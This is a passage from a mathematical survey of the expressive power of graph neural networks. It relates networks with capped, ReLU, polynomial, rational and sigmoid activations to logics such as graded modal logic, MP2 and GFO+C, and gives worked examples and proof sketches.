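| edges to more than half of all nodes | 2 · #y[E(x, y)] − #y[⊤] ≥ 1 |

The formula in the top row is the counting quantifier of graded modal logic (GML), so local MP2 contains GML. Only the bottom row needs the guard ⊤. Formulas can also be nested, as in "x has as many neighbours that have a red neighbour as neighbours that don't".

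Nunn, Schwarzentruber and colleagues independently introduced K#, a close relative of MP2. Sums in K# may also contain a term that is 1 if a given formula is true at x itself and 0 otherwise. MP2 can achieve the same effect by treating the two cases separately, though Schwarzentruber expects this to make some formulas longer.

MP2 includes only part of Presburger arithmetic. It has no variables for numbers, so it cannot express "there is a k such that the number of neighbours is k + k". Bednarczyk and colleagues and Lu and Tan compensate by also allowing congruence modulo d as a choice of ⊛. Benedikt and colleagues do not, so in their version an MP2 quantifier is always a linear equation, a linear inequality or a negated equation. No formula in this version defines "x has an even number of neighbours", because a formula's answer at the centre of a star eventually stops changing as the star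 grows, as a ReLU network's answer does.

### From a network to a formula

An activation function is *capped* if it is constant below some threshold and also constant above another. Truncated ReLU is an example, and so is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Benedikt and colleagues translate any network with capped activation functions into an MP2 formula, provided that the network aggregates by sums and has rational weights. (The activation functions must also turn rational numbers into rational numbers.)

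A layer sums vectors over any number of neighbours, but a formula can only count the neighbours that have some property. The translation works because each layer can produce only finitely many different vectors. The set of vectors that a layer of a given network produces, over all graphs and nodes, is called the *spectrum* of that layer.

*In a network with capped activation functions and rational weights, the spectrum of every layer is finite.*

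The proof goes by induction on the layers. At the start, every entry of every vector is 0 or 1. Suppose that some layer has a finite spectrum. Its entries take finitely many rational values, which have a common denominator D. The weights and biases of the next layer have a common denominator W. Before applying its activation function, the next layer adds up multiples of 1/(D·W), so the total is also a multiple of 1/(D·W), however many neighbours the node has. Only finitely many such multiples lie between the two thresholds of the activation function, and all those beyond the same threshold give the same result, so each entry can take only finitely many values. With truncated ReLU there are at most D·W + 1 values, namely 0, 1/(D·W), 2/(D·W) and so on up to 1.

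The proof does not work for networks that take the mean over the neighbours. A node with one red neighbour among d gets the mean 1/d, and these fractions have no common denominator across all d.

An algorithm can compute a finite list that contains the spectrum and possibly some vectors that no graph produces. For example, suppose a layer computes two entries from the number m of red neighbours, f(m/3) and f(1 − m/3). Each entry can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives sixteen candidate vectors, but only four occur. The extra candidates are harmless because their formulas are never true.

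A small network shows how the formulas arise. Its first layer multiplies the number of red neighbours by 1/3 and applies truncated ReLU. Let red(x) stand for the count #y[E(x, y) ∧ Red(y)]. The layer has four possible values, each with its own formula:

| Value after layer one | Name of the formula | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | φ₀(x) | red(x) = 0 |
| 1/3 | φ₁(x) | red(x) = 1 |
| 2/3 | φ₂(x) | red(x) = 2 |
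| 1 | φ₃(x) | red(x) ≥ 3 |

The second layer adds up the neighbours' values, subtracts the node's own value, halves the result and applies truncated ReLU. The halved number is a multiple of 1/6, so after truncation the layer has seven possible values, from 0 to 1.

To express this layer, the formula sorts the neighbours by their first-layer value. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of neighbours with the values 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each of them is a count that MP2 allows; for example, n₁ is #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ₁(y)]. The neighbours' values add up to (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃)/3. If the node's own value is j/3, the number before truncation is

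(n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ − j) / 6

The second-layer value is therefore 1/2 if n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ equals 3 + j. With n as an abbreviation for n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃, the formula for the value 1/2 is

(φ₀(x) ∧ n = 3) ∨ (φ₁(x) ∧ n = 4) ∨ (φ₂(x) ∧ n = 5) ∨ (φ₃(x) ∧ n = 6)

The other six values have similar formulas. The formula for 0 has ≤ in place of =, and the formula for 1 has ≥, because truncation maps everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The network accepts x if the last value is at least 1/2, so its classifier is the disjunction of the formulas for 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. This disjunction simplifies to the displayed formula with ≥ in place of =.

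On the five-node graph from the start, with the triangle a, b, c, the tail c–d–e and c as the only blue node, the network and the formula agree:

| Node | Red neighbours | Value after layer one | n | Smallest n that the formula accepts | Value after layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1/3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 6 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1/3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
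| e | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Both accept a, b and d.

The general construction follows the same steps for vectors with several entries. The formula for a vector s is a disjunction over the vectors that the node may have had one layer earlier. For each earlier vector and each entry of s, it contains Presburger quantifiers that compare the number to which f is applied with the multiples that f maps to that entry. Each neighbour has exactly one earlier vector, so the sum over the neighbours equals the sum of the possible vectors, each multiplied by the number of neighbours that have it. If the network has a readout, the formula counts all nodes in the same way, with the guard ⊤. Multiplying both sides of each comparison by a common denominator turns the fractions into integers.

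Schwarzentruber gives a variant of this translation for truncated ReLU that needs no list of vectors. If M is a common denominator of all the weights, every entry after layer t is a multiple of 1/Mᵗ. He multiplies the entries by Mᵗ to get whole numbers from 0 to Mᵗ, and writes formulas for these numbers.

### From a formula to a network

In the other direction, the construction for GML, with its 0-or-1 coordinate for each subformula, needs one new rule. For a quantifier with the comparison ≥, the coordinate becomes

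f( λ₁ · S₁ + … + λₖ · Sₖ − δ + 1 )

where each S is the sum of the coordinate for the corresponding φ over the nodes that its guard selects. Since the coordinates are 0 or 1, this sum is the count that the formula needs. The counting rule for GML is the special case with a single count and the coefficient 1.

For example, the condition 2 · red(x) − 3 · blue(x) ≥ 4, where blue(x) is the number of blue neighbours, holds for a node with 8 red and 4 blue neighbours. The weighted sum is 4, and f(4 − 4 + 1) = f(1) = 1. With 6 red and 3 blue neighbours, the sum is 3, so the condition fails and f(3 − 4 + 1) = f(0) = 0. The rule depends on the weighted sum being a whole number, because it is then either at least δ or at most δ − 1, and f never returns a fraction.

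The other comparisons reduce to ≥. For instance, "equal to δ" means "at least δ, and not at least δ + 1".

This translation produces a network whose size is polynomial in the length of the formula and whose weights are all whole numbers. Combining the two translations shows that any network with capped activation functions and rational weights accepts the same nodes as some truncated ReLU network with whole-number weights, in which every coordinate is 0 or 1 at every node once it has settled. Fractional weights can make a network more compact, but they do not let it recognise anything new.

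### The resulting equivalences

The conference version of the paper, by Benedikt, Lu, Motik and Tan, proved two equivalences, and the extended version by Benedikt, Lu and Tan added the one for outgoing edges. All the networks in the table have capped activation functions, sums and rational weights:

| Networks | Logic that defines the same classifiers |
|---|---|
| with readout | MP2 |
| without readout | local MP2 |
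| with readout, but messages travel only from the end of an edge to its start | outgoing-only MP2 |

Benedikt and colleagues show that the results carry over to undirected graphs. On directed graphs, the guards in MP2 formulas select the same sets of nodes that a network can sum over. A network sums the vectors of the nodes x points to and, separately, those of the nodes that point to x. It cannot single out the nodes that do both. An MP2 formula cannot either, because a guard is a single edge condition.

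Networks that use only truncated ReLU can therefore express every classifier that networks with other capped activation functions can. A network with any mixture of capped functions has an equivalent MP2 formula, and that formula has an equivalent network with truncated ReLU alone.

The theorem about AC-GNNs and GML covers only first-order classifiers, but the equivalence with local MP2 applies to every network in its class, and an algorithm can compute the formula from the weights. Questions about such a network can therefore be translated into questions about a formula, though no algorithm can answer all of them for networks with a readout. The equivalence requires sums, capped activation functions and rational weights, whereas the theorem about GML covers AC-GNNs with arbitrary aggregation and combination functions.

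Together, the two theorems imply that any classifier definable in both local MP2 and first-order logic is also definable in GML, because every local MP2 formula has an AC-GNN that captures it. Local MP2 therefore adds to GML only classifiers that first-order logic cannot define. Full MP2 also contains C2, because the networks that capture C2 formulas can use truncated ReLU.

Infinitary GML, which matches AC-GNNs with arbitrary functions, can define everything that local MP2 can. For example, "more red than blue neighbours" is the infinite disjunction, over all k, of "at least k + 1 red neighbours and at most k blue ones". Infinitary GML can also define parity, which local MP2 cannot, so the containment is strict.

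Capping a network's activation function restricts it much less than capping its neighbour counts. A bounded network caps the counts, so it cannot compare arbitrarily large numbers of neighbours. A network with truncated ReLU can count all of a node's neighbours of two kinds, subtract one count from the other, and only then apply the cap, which keeps the result of the comparison and loses only the size of the difference.

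### Irrational weights

The spectrum can be infinite if a weight is irrational. Benedikt and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network on directed graphs that multiplies the number of outgoing edges by √2, subtracts the number of incoming edges and applies truncated ReLU. With t outgoing and u incoming edges, the number before truncation is √2·t − u:

| Outgoing edges | Incoming edges | Value |
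|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.414… |
| 2 | 2 | 0.828… |
| 3 | 4 | 0.243… |
| 4 | 5 | 0.657… |
| 5 | 7 | 0.071… |

The list never ends, and no value between 0 and 1 appears twice, because otherwise √2 would be a ratio of whole numbers.

The equivalence also fails for such weights, as an undirected version of the example shows. Consider a network that computes f(√2·r − b), where r and b are the numbers of red and blue neighbours. On a star whose centre has r red and b blue leaves, all leaves of one colour satisfy the same formulas, so any MP2 formula is equivalent to a Boolean combination of finitely many comparisons αr + βb ≥ γ with integers α, β and γ. If r grows while b stays within 2 of √2·r, then αr + βb is roughly (α + β√2)·r, which tends to plus or minus infinity unless α and β are both 0. Each comparison is therefore either always true or always false once r is large enough, and the formula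 gives the same answer on all large stars of this kind. The network, however, accepts some of them and rejects others. If n is the whole number just below √2·r, it accepts the star with b = n − 1, where √2·r − b is at least 1, and rejects the star with b = n + 1, where √2·r − b is negative.

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which are rational, so the condition holds for any network in use as long as the arithmetic is exact.

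### The size of the formula

The formula can be far longer than the description of the network. Benedikt and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network with the single weight 1/k, whose spectrum has k + 1 values. Writing down k takes only about log k digits, so the spectrum is exponentially larger than the description. If the weight is 1/1,000,000, the spectrum has 1,000,001 values, and the translation produces a formula for each. Later layers enlarge the spectrum further because the denominators multiply.

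Trained weights usually have large denominators. In the common 32-bit format, a weight between 1/2 and 1 is a multiple of 1/2²⁴. Each entry of a truncated ReLU layer with such weights can take up to 16,777,217 values, and each entry of a second layer can take up to about 280 trillion. So the equivalence describes what these networks can express, but the construction does not produce a readable formula. Simplifying the formula sometimes helps, as it did in the example with the weight 1/3.

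### The threshold and the shape of the cap

The equivalence concerns yes-or-no answers, which the network gives by comparing its last value with 1/2. Networks that accept the same nodes can have different outputs before this comparison. The example network has seven possible outputs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, but the network built from its formula outputs only 0 and 1. If the class of networks allows every capped function, the position of the threshold does not matter, because the formula lists the vectors on the accepting side. The position can matter if the class allows only one activation function. For example, a function with values between 0 and 1/4 never reaches 1/2, so a network that uses only this function accepts no nodes.

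The definition of a capped function allows the same constant on both sides, and even functions that are constant everywhere, which give every node the same vector. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2025), in *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions*, therefore require the two constants to differ, and call such functions *uneven*. Every capped activation function they know of in machine learning is uneven.

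Their main result on capped functions concerns networks that may also contain *linear layers*, which apply no activation function. With rational weights, all uneven capped functions then give the same numerical outputs, not merely the same yes-or-no answers. The proof replaces each function by a sum of steps. If the number before activation is always a multiple of 1/3, for instance, truncated ReLU of x equals

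1/3 · step(x) + 1/3 · step(x − 1/3) + 1/3 · step(x − 2/3)

where step is the step function. Conversely, an uneven function can imitate a step. Numbers that are multiples of 1/d are either at most 0 or at least 1/d, and a linear map can stretch this gap until the two groups lie beyond opposite thresholds of the function.

Linear layers also let networks express properties that local MP2 cannot. With a cap in every layer, a node can send only finitely many different messages, so it cannot always send the exact number of its green neighbours. With a linear layer, it can. A network can therefore check whether equal numbers of two-step walks from x end at green nodes and at blue nodes, which no local MP2 formula defines.

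Networks that combine capped functions with linear layers still recognise fewer node properties than ReLU networks. *The Boolean Power of ReLU* (Barceló, Lanzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for every collection of capped functions, even with arbitrary real weights.

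## What more can ReLU networks express?

A single ReLU layer can output the exact number of a node's green neighbours, however large that number is. The spectrum of such a layer contains every natural number, whereas a capped activation function with rational weights always gives a finite spectrum. The translation into MP2 needs a finite one, because it has a separate formula φₖ(y) for each value k that a neighbour y can have. If the next layer adds up the neighbours' values, the translation has to write the sum as

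1 · #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ₁(y)] + 2 · #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ₂(y)] + 3 · #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ₃(y)] + …

With infinitely many values this expression never ends, so it is not a formula.

### Counting walks of two steps

The endless sum has a simple meaning. If each neighbour of x holds its number of green neighbours, the total is the number of two-step walks from x that end at a green node. Benedikt and colleagues therefore extend local MP2 with *two-hop Presburger quantifiers*, which count such walks directly. On undirected graphs a two-hop quantifier is a condition of the form

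λ₁ · #(z, y)[E(x, z) ∧ E(z, y) ∧ φ₁(y)] + … + μ₁ · #y[E(x, y) ∧ ψ₁(y)] + … ⊛ δ

The terms with two variables count pairs (z, y), including pairs in which the walk returns to x. The remaining terms count neighbours, as in MP2. The formula φ₁ can restrict only the end of the walk, y, not the middle node z.

Benedikt and colleagues prove that a ReLU AC-GNN captures every formula of this logic. As in the earlier constructions, each subformula has a coordinate that ends up as 0 or 1. A two-hop quantifier with the comparison ≥ takes three layers:

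1. Each node z adds up the coordinate for φ₁ over its neighbours and stores the exact count. ReLU leaves the count unchanged because it is not negative.
2. Each node x adds up the stored counts of its neighbours, combines all the terms into the weighted total w, and stores ReLU(δ − w).
3. Each node computes ReLU(1 − the stored number).

If w is at least δ, the second step gives 0 and the third gives 1. Otherwise w is at most δ − 1, because it is a whole number, so the second step gives at least 1 and the third gives 0. (The formula in the paper has δ − 1 in place of δ, which would also accept w = δ − 1.)

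One example is the property "as many two-step walks from x end at green nodes as at blue nodes". The test graphs have a white centre v with two white neighbours, g and b. Node g also has some green leaves, and node b has some blue leaves. In the first layer, every node counts its green and its blue neighbours. In the second, v adds up its neighbours' counts for each colour and applies ReLU to the green total minus the blue total, and to the blue total minus the green total. The third layer subtracts both results from 1.

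| Leaves | g after layer one | b after layer one | v after layer two | v after layer three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 green, 3 blue | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 green, 4 blue | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 |

With truncated ReLU in the first layer, g would hold (1, 0) and b would hold (0, 1) in both graphs, so the network would accept v in both. Dividing the counts by 10 before truncation would help only up to ten leaves.

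No other choice of weights helps either. For any AC-GNN with capped activation functions, we show by induction on the layers that v, g, b, the green leaves and the blue leaves each have a vector that is the same in all graphs of this family with enough leaves of both colours. This holds initially because the vectors depend only on the colours. Each layer preserves it for v and the leaves, since v always has two neighbours and each leaf has one. Node g receives one vector from v and n equal vectors from its n leaves, so each entry before activation is s + n·t, where s and t are the same in all graphs with enough leaves. If t is 0, the number of leaves has no effect. Otherwise s + n·t passes one of the activation function's thresholds as n grows, after which the output is constant. The same holds for b.

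So once n is large enough, the network gives the same answer at v whether the graph has n green and n blue leaves or n green and n + 1 blue leaves, although only the first graph has the property. ReLU AC-GNNs are therefore strictly more expressive than AC-GNNs with capped activation functions. Benedikt and colleagues use the finite spectrum to find where the answers stop changing, but the induction works for any real weights. The induction does not cover networks with a readout, which could compare the numbers of green and blue nodes directly.

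### What linear layers restore

The induction fails if g can pass on its count through a linear layer, which applies no activation function. In their December 2025 paper on activation functions, Barceló and colleagues study networks with linear layers through MPLang, a small language whose expressions compute a number at every node. The basic expressions are the constant 1 and the colours, where "green" is 1 at green nodes and 0 elsewhere. Larger expressions add two expressions, multiply one by a real number, apply an activation function to one, or sum an expression e over a node's neighbours, written ◇e. With an activation function σ, the language computes exactly what AC-GNNs compute when each layer uses either σ or no activation function. Linear layers don't let ReLU networks compute anything new, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

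Barceló and colleagues show that every MPLang expression without an activation function is a weighted sum of the numbers of i-step walks from v, for various i, and the numbers of those walks that end at each colour. These expressions can state the condition ◇◇green − ◇◇blue > 0, which first-order logic cannot, but they cannot state "v has a red neighbour and a blue neighbour". A star with a white centre and two leaves shows why. Every walk count at the centre is a linear function of the numbers of red and blue leaves. An expression's value for one red and one blue leaf is therefore the average of its values for two red leaves and for two blue leaves, so it cannot be positive unless one of those is.

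Adding the step function, or any other uneven capped function, removes this weakness. The language can then express "and", "or" and "not", as well as every formula with two-hop quantifiers, since the two-hop count for φ is ◇◇ applied to the 0-or-1 expression for φ. It can also express the property that separated ReLU from capped functions, as the condition ◇◇green = ◇◇blue. Settling whether ReLU can still do more than a capped function with linear layers therefore requires a different proof.

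Barceló and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can compute some numerical outputs that capped networks with linear layers cannot. Their example is ReLU(◇red − ◇blue), the number by which a node's red neighbours exceed its blue ones. If a capped network with linear layers could compute this number, swapping the colours would give a network that computes the excess of blue over red. At a node with r red and b blue neighbours, the two outputs would add up to |r − b|.

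The proof evaluates such a network on deep trees with two kinds of white nodes. One kind has r red and b blue neighbours, and the other has b red and r blue neighbours. Each red or blue node has one white neighbour of each kind, except at the ends of the tree, which are too far from the root to matter. A coloured node therefore adds up the values of both kinds, and swapping r and b does not change the result. The value at the root is then a sum of polynomials in r and b, each multiplied by a factor that takes finitely many values and does not change when r and b are swapped, plus a term that takes finitely many values.

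Suppose this value is always |r − b|. The factors take only finitely many values, so for infinitely many differences d, one polynomial describes the output at both (r, b) and (b, r), up to a constant in each case. This polynomial depends only on r − b, so we can write it as C(r − b). Then C(d) = d − c for infinitely many positive d, and since C is a polynomial, C(t) = t − c for every t. But swapping r and b gives C(−d) = d − c′ for infinitely many d, which is a contradiction because −d − c = d − c′ holds for at most one d.

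This result adds linear layers to the earlier separation, but it is weaker because it separates only numerical outputs, whereas Benedikt and colleagues separated yes-or-no classifiers. The ReLU expression in the example is positive exactly when v has more red than blue neighbours, and one capped layer can decide that.

### The separation for yes-or-no answers

Barceló and colleagues settled the remaining question in August 2026, in *The Boolean Power of ReLU*. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol (Pro) generated the proof from a single prompt, and the authors and Claude Fable 5 then checked and revised it. The classifier uses two colours, red and blue. Each neighbour w of v computes

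ReLU( red neighbours of w − blue neighbours of w + 1 )

and the network accepts v if these numbers add up to more than the number of v's neighbours minus 4.

The test graphs have five groups of equal size, O, A⁺, A⁻, B⁺ and B⁻. Nodes in A⁺ and B⁺ are red and all others are blue. With 200 nodes in each group, one can choose the edges as follows. Each node in O has 120 neighbours in O and one in each of the other groups. Each node in A⁺ has r neighbours in A⁺ and 200 − r in A⁻, and each node in A⁻ has r neighbours in A⁻ and 200 − r in A⁺. The groups B⁺ and B⁻ have the same pattern with 130 in place of r. A node in O has 124 neighbours, so the classifier accepts it if its neighbours' numbers add up to more than 120:

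| r | Number from A⁺ | Number from A⁻ | Number from B⁺ | Number from B⁻ | Total at a node in O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 62 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 122 | yes |
| 129 | 58 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 118 | no |

The neighbours in O also contribute 0. Without ReLU, the neighbour in A⁻ would contribute −62 in the first row, cancelling the 62 from A⁺. Linear layers can never avoid this cancellation. When all nodes sum over their neighbours, the new values of A⁺ and A⁻ add up to 200 times the sum of their old values, plus twice the value of O. This total does not depend on r. A node in O receives only the sum of the two values, so linear layers alone cannot give it any information about r.

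A capped function can break the symmetry between A⁺ and A⁻, but its output contains too little information. If the groups grow while the proportions stay fixed, any value that depends on the proportions grows without limit, so the capped function returns one of two constants, depending on the value's sign. At a node in A⁺ or A⁻, this sign depends on the proportions of edges in A and in O, but not on those in B, and the reverse holds for B⁺ and B⁻. The network can therefore test conditions on A and on B separately, but it cannot add the two excesses and compare the sum with the number of edges in O, as the ReLU classifier does.

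The last step of the proof is to choose proportions for which the two sides of this comparison are equal and none of the network's finitely many tests is close to changing its result. A slightly larger and a slightly smaller r then give two graphs. When these graphs are large enough, the capped network computes the same number at the nodes in O in both, while the ReLU classifier gives different answers.

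The logic with two-hop quantifiers cannot express the classifier either, because capped networks with linear layers can express every formula of that logic. The logic is therefore only a lower bound on what ReLU networks can compute.

### An upper bound with arithmetic on numbers

A logic can also handle an infinite spectrum by using variables for numbers. A single formula φ(y, k), meaning "y has the value k", then replaces a separate formula for each value. First-order logic with counting, FO+C, has variables for nodes and for whole numbers up to some bound. Its formulas can do arithmetic on the numbers, and its counting terms give the number of ways to satisfy a formula. The guarded fragment, GFO+C, uses only two node variables, and its node quantifiers range only over the neighbours of the current node.

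GFO+C can write the sum that MP2 could not. The number of two-step walks from x to green nodes is

#(y, j)[ E(x, y) ∧ j < #x(E(y, x) ∧ Green(x)) ]

This term counts the pairs (y, j) where y is a neighbour and j is a non-negative integer smaller than y's number of green neighbours. In the example with three green leaves, the pairs are (g, 0), (g, 1) and (g, 2), so the term equals 3.

Grohe proved that every classifier computed by a single GNN with rational weights and piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, is definable in GFO+C. His networks may use a feedforward neural network to compute each message and each new node vector. Much of the proof shows how formulas can carry out the network's arithmetic on fractions, at least approximately, including sums over any number of neighbours. With the network construction for GML by Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, this gives

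GML ⊊ classifiers of such GNNs ⊊ GFO+C

where ⊊ means that the class on the left is strictly smaller. The classifier "more red than blue neighbours" shows that the lower inclusion is strict. Parity shows that the upper one is strict too. No ReLU network with sums computes it, as Soeteman and colleagues also prove, while GFO+C defines it by ∃k (k + k = #y E(x, y)).

All of this concerns uniform expressibility.

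### One network for each graph size

Grohe's exact match between GNNs and a logic is non-uniform, meaning that it concerns families with a separate network for each number n of graph nodes. The networks in a family have bounded depth, and their *weight*, which is the number of computation nodes plus the absolute values of all parameters, grows at most polynomially in n. The matching logic is GFO+C with *built-in relations*, which are arbitrary relations on numbers that formulas can use and that are fixed independently of the graph. These relations need not be computable, and there need not be an algorithm that produces the networks in a family.

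Parity separates the two settings. For any whole number k, the expression

ReLU(d − k + 1) − 2 · ReLU(d − k) + ReLU(d − k − 1)

is 1 if d = k and 0 for every other whole number d. Adding these expressions for k = 0, 2, 4 and so on up to n gives 1 if d is even and 0 if d is odd, for every d up to n. The depth does not depend on n, and the weight grows roughly like n². The family therefore meets Grohe's conditions, although no single ReLU network computes parity on all graphs.

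The non-uniform theorem covers many more networks than the uniform one. The weights may be any real numbers, and the activation function may be ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent or any other function that can be approximated well enough by piecewise linear functions with short rational descriptions. Grohe approximates such networks by ones with rational weights and piecewise linear activation functions, and then applies the uniform theorem.

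The theorem also places these families in *TC⁰*, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. In non-uniform TC⁰ the circuits for different input sizes may be unrelated, while in uniform TC⁰ a simple algorithm produces them all. A single GNN with rational weights and piecewise linear activations can express only problems in uniform TC⁰.

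GNN families with a readout and random initial numbers at the nodes are exactly as expressive as non-uniform TC⁰, if they must answer correctly with probability at least 3/4. These numbers are very likely to all differ, so they order the nodes, and FO+C with built-in relations is known to define everything in TC⁰ on ordered graphs. It is not known whether the readout is necessary.

### The search for an exact logic

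MPLang with ReLU computes the same functions as ReLU AC-GNNs, so in a trivial sense an exact language already exists. But its expressions are the network's operations written out, so translating a network into MPLang does not make it easier to reason about. Schwarzentruber wrote in October 2025 that no clear correspondence was known between ReLU networks and a logic in the style of MP2.

The closest result since then concerns a larger class of models. *Neuro-Relational Programs* (Soeteman, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) defines programs over databases in which every table entry carries a vector. A program combines tables by rules, as a database query does, multiplies and adds the vectors of the matching entries, and transforms the results with ReLU networks. The paper proves that these programs have exactly the same expressive power as the logic FOCQ, which extends first-order logic with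 counting to structures that carry real numbers. On ordered databases without such numbers, FOCQ defines exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. This equivalence does not carry over to GNNs, because a single rule can combine three edges and so count the triangles at a node, which no AC-GNN can do.

A logic that exactly captures ReLU AC-GNNs on undirected graphs must be undecidable if an algorithm can translate each network into an equivalent formula. Undecidable means that no algorithm can tell for every formula whether some graph satisfies it. Benedikt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can tell for every such network whether it accepts some node of some graph. If the logic were decidable, translating the network and checking whether the formula is satisfiable would be such an algorithm. The cause is again that ReLU passes on exact counts. If x has m neighbours with n green neighbours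 each, x has m·n two-step walks to green nodes, so networks can check multiplications. No algorithm can tell for every equation with addition and multiplication whether it has a solution in the whole numbers.

On directed graphs, the same obstacle rules out a decidable logic for ReLU networks that send messages in both directions or have a readout. It does not apply to ReLU networks that have no readout and send messages only from the end of an edge to its start. Benedikt and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether such a network accepts some node. The algorithm describes the infinite spectrum by formulas of Presburger arithmetic extended with the *Kleene star*, which turns a set of vectors into the set of all finite sums of its members. These formulas describe the vectors a node can have, but not which nodes of a given graph have them, so they do not yet provide a logic for the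 classifiers.

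## Can networks with rational or smooth activation functions still express modal logic?

The network built from a GML formula relies on truncated ReLU to bring every truth value to exactly 0 or 1 after each sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, and the errors add up.

Suppose every node with d neighbours sends sigmoid(15 − 10d) to approximate "1 if d = 1, and 0 otherwise". This gives 0.9933 for d = 1 and 0.0067 for d = 2. A node whose 149 neighbours have two neighbours each then receives a total of 0.997, more than a node receives from a single neighbour with d = 1. Doubling both weights only raises the number of neighbours needed for this error to about 22,000.

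Grohe noted in 2021 that the proof for GML adapts easily to ReLU, but not obviously to the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region exactly when their activation function is not a polynomial. Grohe asked whether a similar condition determines which activation functions are enough for GML. This is difficult to answer because sums over neighbours do not stay in a bounded region.

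Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, prove that sum networks with any continuous non-polynomial activation function can express every GML formula on graphs of a given size, though the network may depend on that size. A network produces only finitely many vectors on graphs of one size, so close approximations of the required functions suffice. If the number of neighbours per node is bounded, a single network can express the formula on graphs of every size.

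Under Grohe's definition, a network expresses a formula on unrestricted graphs if its output is at least 1 − ε where the formula is true and at most ε where it is false, with the same ε < 1/2 for all graphs.

### Polynomials

A polynomial can output an exact 0, but only at finitely many inputs. For some formulas this is enough. If every node with d neighbours sends (d − 1)(d − 2), a node can subtract the total it receives from 1. The result is 1 if all its neighbours have at most two neighbours, and at most −1 otherwise. For the formula "every neighbour of x has *at least* two neighbours", or

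¬∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ ¬∃≥2 x E(y, x) )

the polynomial would have to be 0 at every d ≥ 2 but not at d = 1, which is impossible.

More layers do not help, as Khalife (2023), in *The Logic of Rational Graph Neural Networks*, shows. (He puts the formula's depth at 3, because his measure counts more than nested quantifiers.) His proof uses trees whose root has m neighbours, the i-th of which is joined to kᵢ leaves. The formula is true at the root exactly when no kᵢ is 0. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

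1. The network's output at the root is a polynomial P in k₁, …, kₘ. Its degree has a bound that depends on the network but not on m, because adding up m polynomials does not raise the degree.
2. Choose m larger than this bound. Every monomial of P − 1/2 then leaves out at least one variable.
3. Pick the monomial whose list of exponents (a₁, …, aₘ) is longest as a vector, and set each kᵢ to t to the power aᵢ. All monomials become powers of t, and the chosen one becomes the highest. For large t, its coefficient alone decides whether the network accepts.
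4. The chosen monomial leaves out some kⱼ, which therefore equals t⁰ = 1. Changing kⱼ to 0 deletes only monomials that contain kⱼ, so the network's answer stays the same, while the formula changes from true to false.

For example, if P − 1/2 is k₁k₂ + k₁k₃ + k₂k₃ − 5, in step 3 we can choose the term k₁k₂ and set k₁ = k₂ = t and k₃ = 1. The value is then t² + 2t − 5, and changing k₃ to 0 gives t² − 5. Both are positive for large t.

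Khalife also describes a fragment of GML that polynomial networks can express. It contains formulas such as "x has a neighbour that has a neighbour with at least three red neighbours", and their negations. For this formula, the network maps each vertex's number of red neighbours, c, to c(c − 1)(c − 2), which is 0 for c < 3 and at least 6 otherwise. Each later sum over neighbours is still 0 for "false" and at least 1 for "true".

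### Rational functions

Khalife states his theorem for all rational activation functions, meaning ratios of polynomials whose denominator is never 0. An earlier version of the paper treated only polynomials. But step 1 fails for rational functions in general, because the degree can grow with the number of neighbours. If each neighbour sends 1/(1 + kᵢ²), the sum over m neighbours has a common denominator of degree 2m.

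The general statement is in fact false. This rational network expresses the same formula on all graphs:

1. Each node w counts its neighbours. Call the result d(w).
2. Each node w adds up its neighbours' counts to get D(w), and computes g(w) = 1/(1 + D(w)²·(d(w) − 1)²).
3. Each node v adds up g over its neighbours to get S, and outputs 1/(1 + 4S²).

If some neighbour w of v has no neighbour but v, then g(w) = 1, so S is at least 1 and the output is at most 1/5. If instead v has m neighbours and each neighbour w has at least two neighbours, then v contributes m to D(w) and another node contributes at least 1, so g(w) is at most 1/(1 + (m + 1)²). S is then at most 1/5, and the output is at least 25/29, or about 0.86.

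A single activation function, such as σ(x) = x³ + 1/(1 + x²), is enough for the whole network. Here σ(x) − σ(−x) = 2x³ and σ(x) + σ(−x) = 2/(1 + x²), and linear combinations of shifted cubes give x² and x.

The network works because D(w) is an upper bound on the number of messages v adds up, so w can make its own error small enough. The same method works for every GML formula if the nodes first collect such bounds over as many steps as the formula needs. The method requires an unbounded activation function, since otherwise nodes could not pass on their degrees.

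Khalife concluded that being non-polynomial is not the condition Grohe was looking for. His argument for rational functions does not prove this, but a later theorem about the sigmoid does.

### The sigmoid and other Pfaffian functions

Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2025), in *Is Uniform Expressivity Too Restrictive?*, prove that no fixed sum network with the sigmoid or tanh expresses "every neighbour of x has at least two neighbours" on all graphs. Their theorem covers a class of *Pfaffian* functions. A function is Pfaffian if it is the last in a finite chain of analytic functions, where each function's derivative is a polynomial in the input, that function and the earlier ones. Tanh forms a chain by itself because its derivative is 1 − tanh². Polynomials, the exponential function, the sigmoid and arctan are also Pfaffian. The sine is not, because a non-constant Pfaffian function has only finitely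 many zeros. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, use the same framework to study how well GNNs generalise.

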